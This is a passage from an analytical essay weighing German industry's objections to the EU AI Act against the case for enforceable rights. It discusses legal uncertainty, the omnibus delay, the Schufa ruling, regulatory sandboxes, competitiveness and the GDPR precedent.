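German industry objects more to the Act's unclear rules than to its aims. In *Verordnung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, an interview with the newspaper MOZ, Janis Hecker of Bitkom called legal uncertainty the biggest problem. This uncertainty could hold a company back. For example, a start-up that sorts CVs may not know whether it falls under the exception for narrow procedural tasks. It risks a fine if it wrongly relies on the exception, but may pay for unnecessary documentation if it doesn't. Its investors will probably ask about both risks. A large competitor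 faces the same uncertainty but has a legal department to help deal with it.

Supporters of the Act can answer that a common EU law reduces uncertainty, since companies would otherwise face up to 27 national ones. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists legal certainty and "AI made in Europe" as a selling point among the Act's benefits, and hampered innovation among its difficulties. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a common law helps a company that sells in several countries only once standards and guidelines explain what the law requires, and these came late.

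The omnibus has not ended complaints that the Act overregulates. "A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem", published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, still made that charge. Gstrein, in *The EU AI Act*, criticised the omnibus from the other side while it was still a proposal, arguing that its lack of vision threatened constitutional control of AI. Delay also has drawbacks for industry, because companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than necessary and their slower competitors learned that waiting can benefit them.

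The case for enforceable rights starts from how little an individual can find out. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the software scored her or the other applicants. German equal treatment law entitles her to compensation if the employer discriminated against her, but she normally has to claim it within two months and must first present facts that suggest discrimination. The Act's logs, documentation and right to an explanation could supply such facts, but in practice only from the new date.

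Industry can reply that people already have rights against automated decisions. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice held, in a case about Germany's best-known credit agency, Schufa, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. This protection is substantial, though critics of the delay sometimes imply there is none. But it is weaker where a human really makes the decision with the software's help, as is common in hiring. It also depends on somebody suspecting a problem and complaining, whereas the Act would make the provider look for faults before selling the software.

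Even when it applies in full, the AI Act will give individuals only limited rights. Anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. The Act gives no right to damages, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, cover software, but they concern injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help someone who was unfairly refused a job.

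### Europe's competitors

The other industrial argument is that strict early regulation is likely to strengthen foreign rivals that face no comparable demands, as Schmid writes in *History repeats itself with Europes AI Act*, an opinion piece in the Börsen-Zeitung. However, an American or Chinese company that sells an AI system in the EU has the same duties there as a German one, so the Act gives it no legal advantage in the European market.

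Schmid's argument is stronger on company size and home markets. Documentation costs about the same whether a product has fifty customers or fifty thousand, so it is a bigger burden for small companies, and European AI companies are often small. An American start-up can also grow at home first and deal with the Act later, when it has the money, while a start-up in Dortmund has to comply from the beginning if its first customers are in Germany and its product is high-risk.

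In *Stellungnahme*, a written statement for the Bundestag, Geuter expected companies in high-risk fields to be somewhat more restricted than their global competitors, and other providers not to be significantly burdened. He therefore thought the overall effect on competitiveness would be rather small, but warned that such forecasts need caution. His estimate is reasonable for the many companies that make translation tools or spam filters. A small overall effect would not help a company whose only product ranks job applicants, because that is a high-risk use.

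The Act tries to help such companies with regulatory sandboxes (in German, KI-Reallabore), where they can develop and test systems under an authority's guidance. If a company follows that guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaches of the Act. ZEVEDI's *Digitalgespräch 71*, a podcast with Buchheim on these sandboxes, presents the Act's strict requirements as a shot in the dark, made before anybody really knew the dangers of AI, and the sandboxes as a way to correct them later. This is an unusually candid defence of the law, and it implies that the first companies bear the cost of complying with rules that may turn out to be wrong, unless they get a place in a sandbox, which could itself become a competitive advantage.

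### What evidence there is

Nobody can yet have measured how the high-risk duties affect innovation or citizens, because these duties have never applied. Companies may have changed their plans in anticipation, and they have certainly paid for legal advice, but managers who say in surveys that the Act holds them back are reporting their expectations. Claims of success are also expectations. If "AI made in Europe" is an advantage, buyers should eventually prefer certified European systems or pay more for them, but there is no good evidence so far that they do.

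The Act's effects are also hard to separate from Europe's other difficulties. *Panel discussion EU AI Act*, a report from the research centre hessian.AI, lists hurdles that start-ups would face even without the Act: scarce venture capital, a fragmented market, a lack of large European technology companies and strict data protection. The panel viewed the law mostly favourably and its list is opinion, but most of these hurdles clearly predate the Act.

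*3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, interprets the incomplete spread of ChatGPT in German companies as a sign that an American model only partly fits local routines, laws and business models. It suggests that this gives European developers an opportunity to adapt models to particular industries. Poor fit may explain the slow uptake, but so may practical problems such as old software or a lack of staff, and the usage figures don't distinguish between these causes.

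The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) is the nearest precedent, and it gives the critics some support. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to disappear, while the number of new apps fell by half. Users may have been better off without some of the lost apps. The comparison is also loose, because the GDPR affected almost every app that handled personal data, whereas the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a much smaller group.

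Even when a delay is visible, people can blame the wrong law for it. In 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March but to users in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority had asked for more information.
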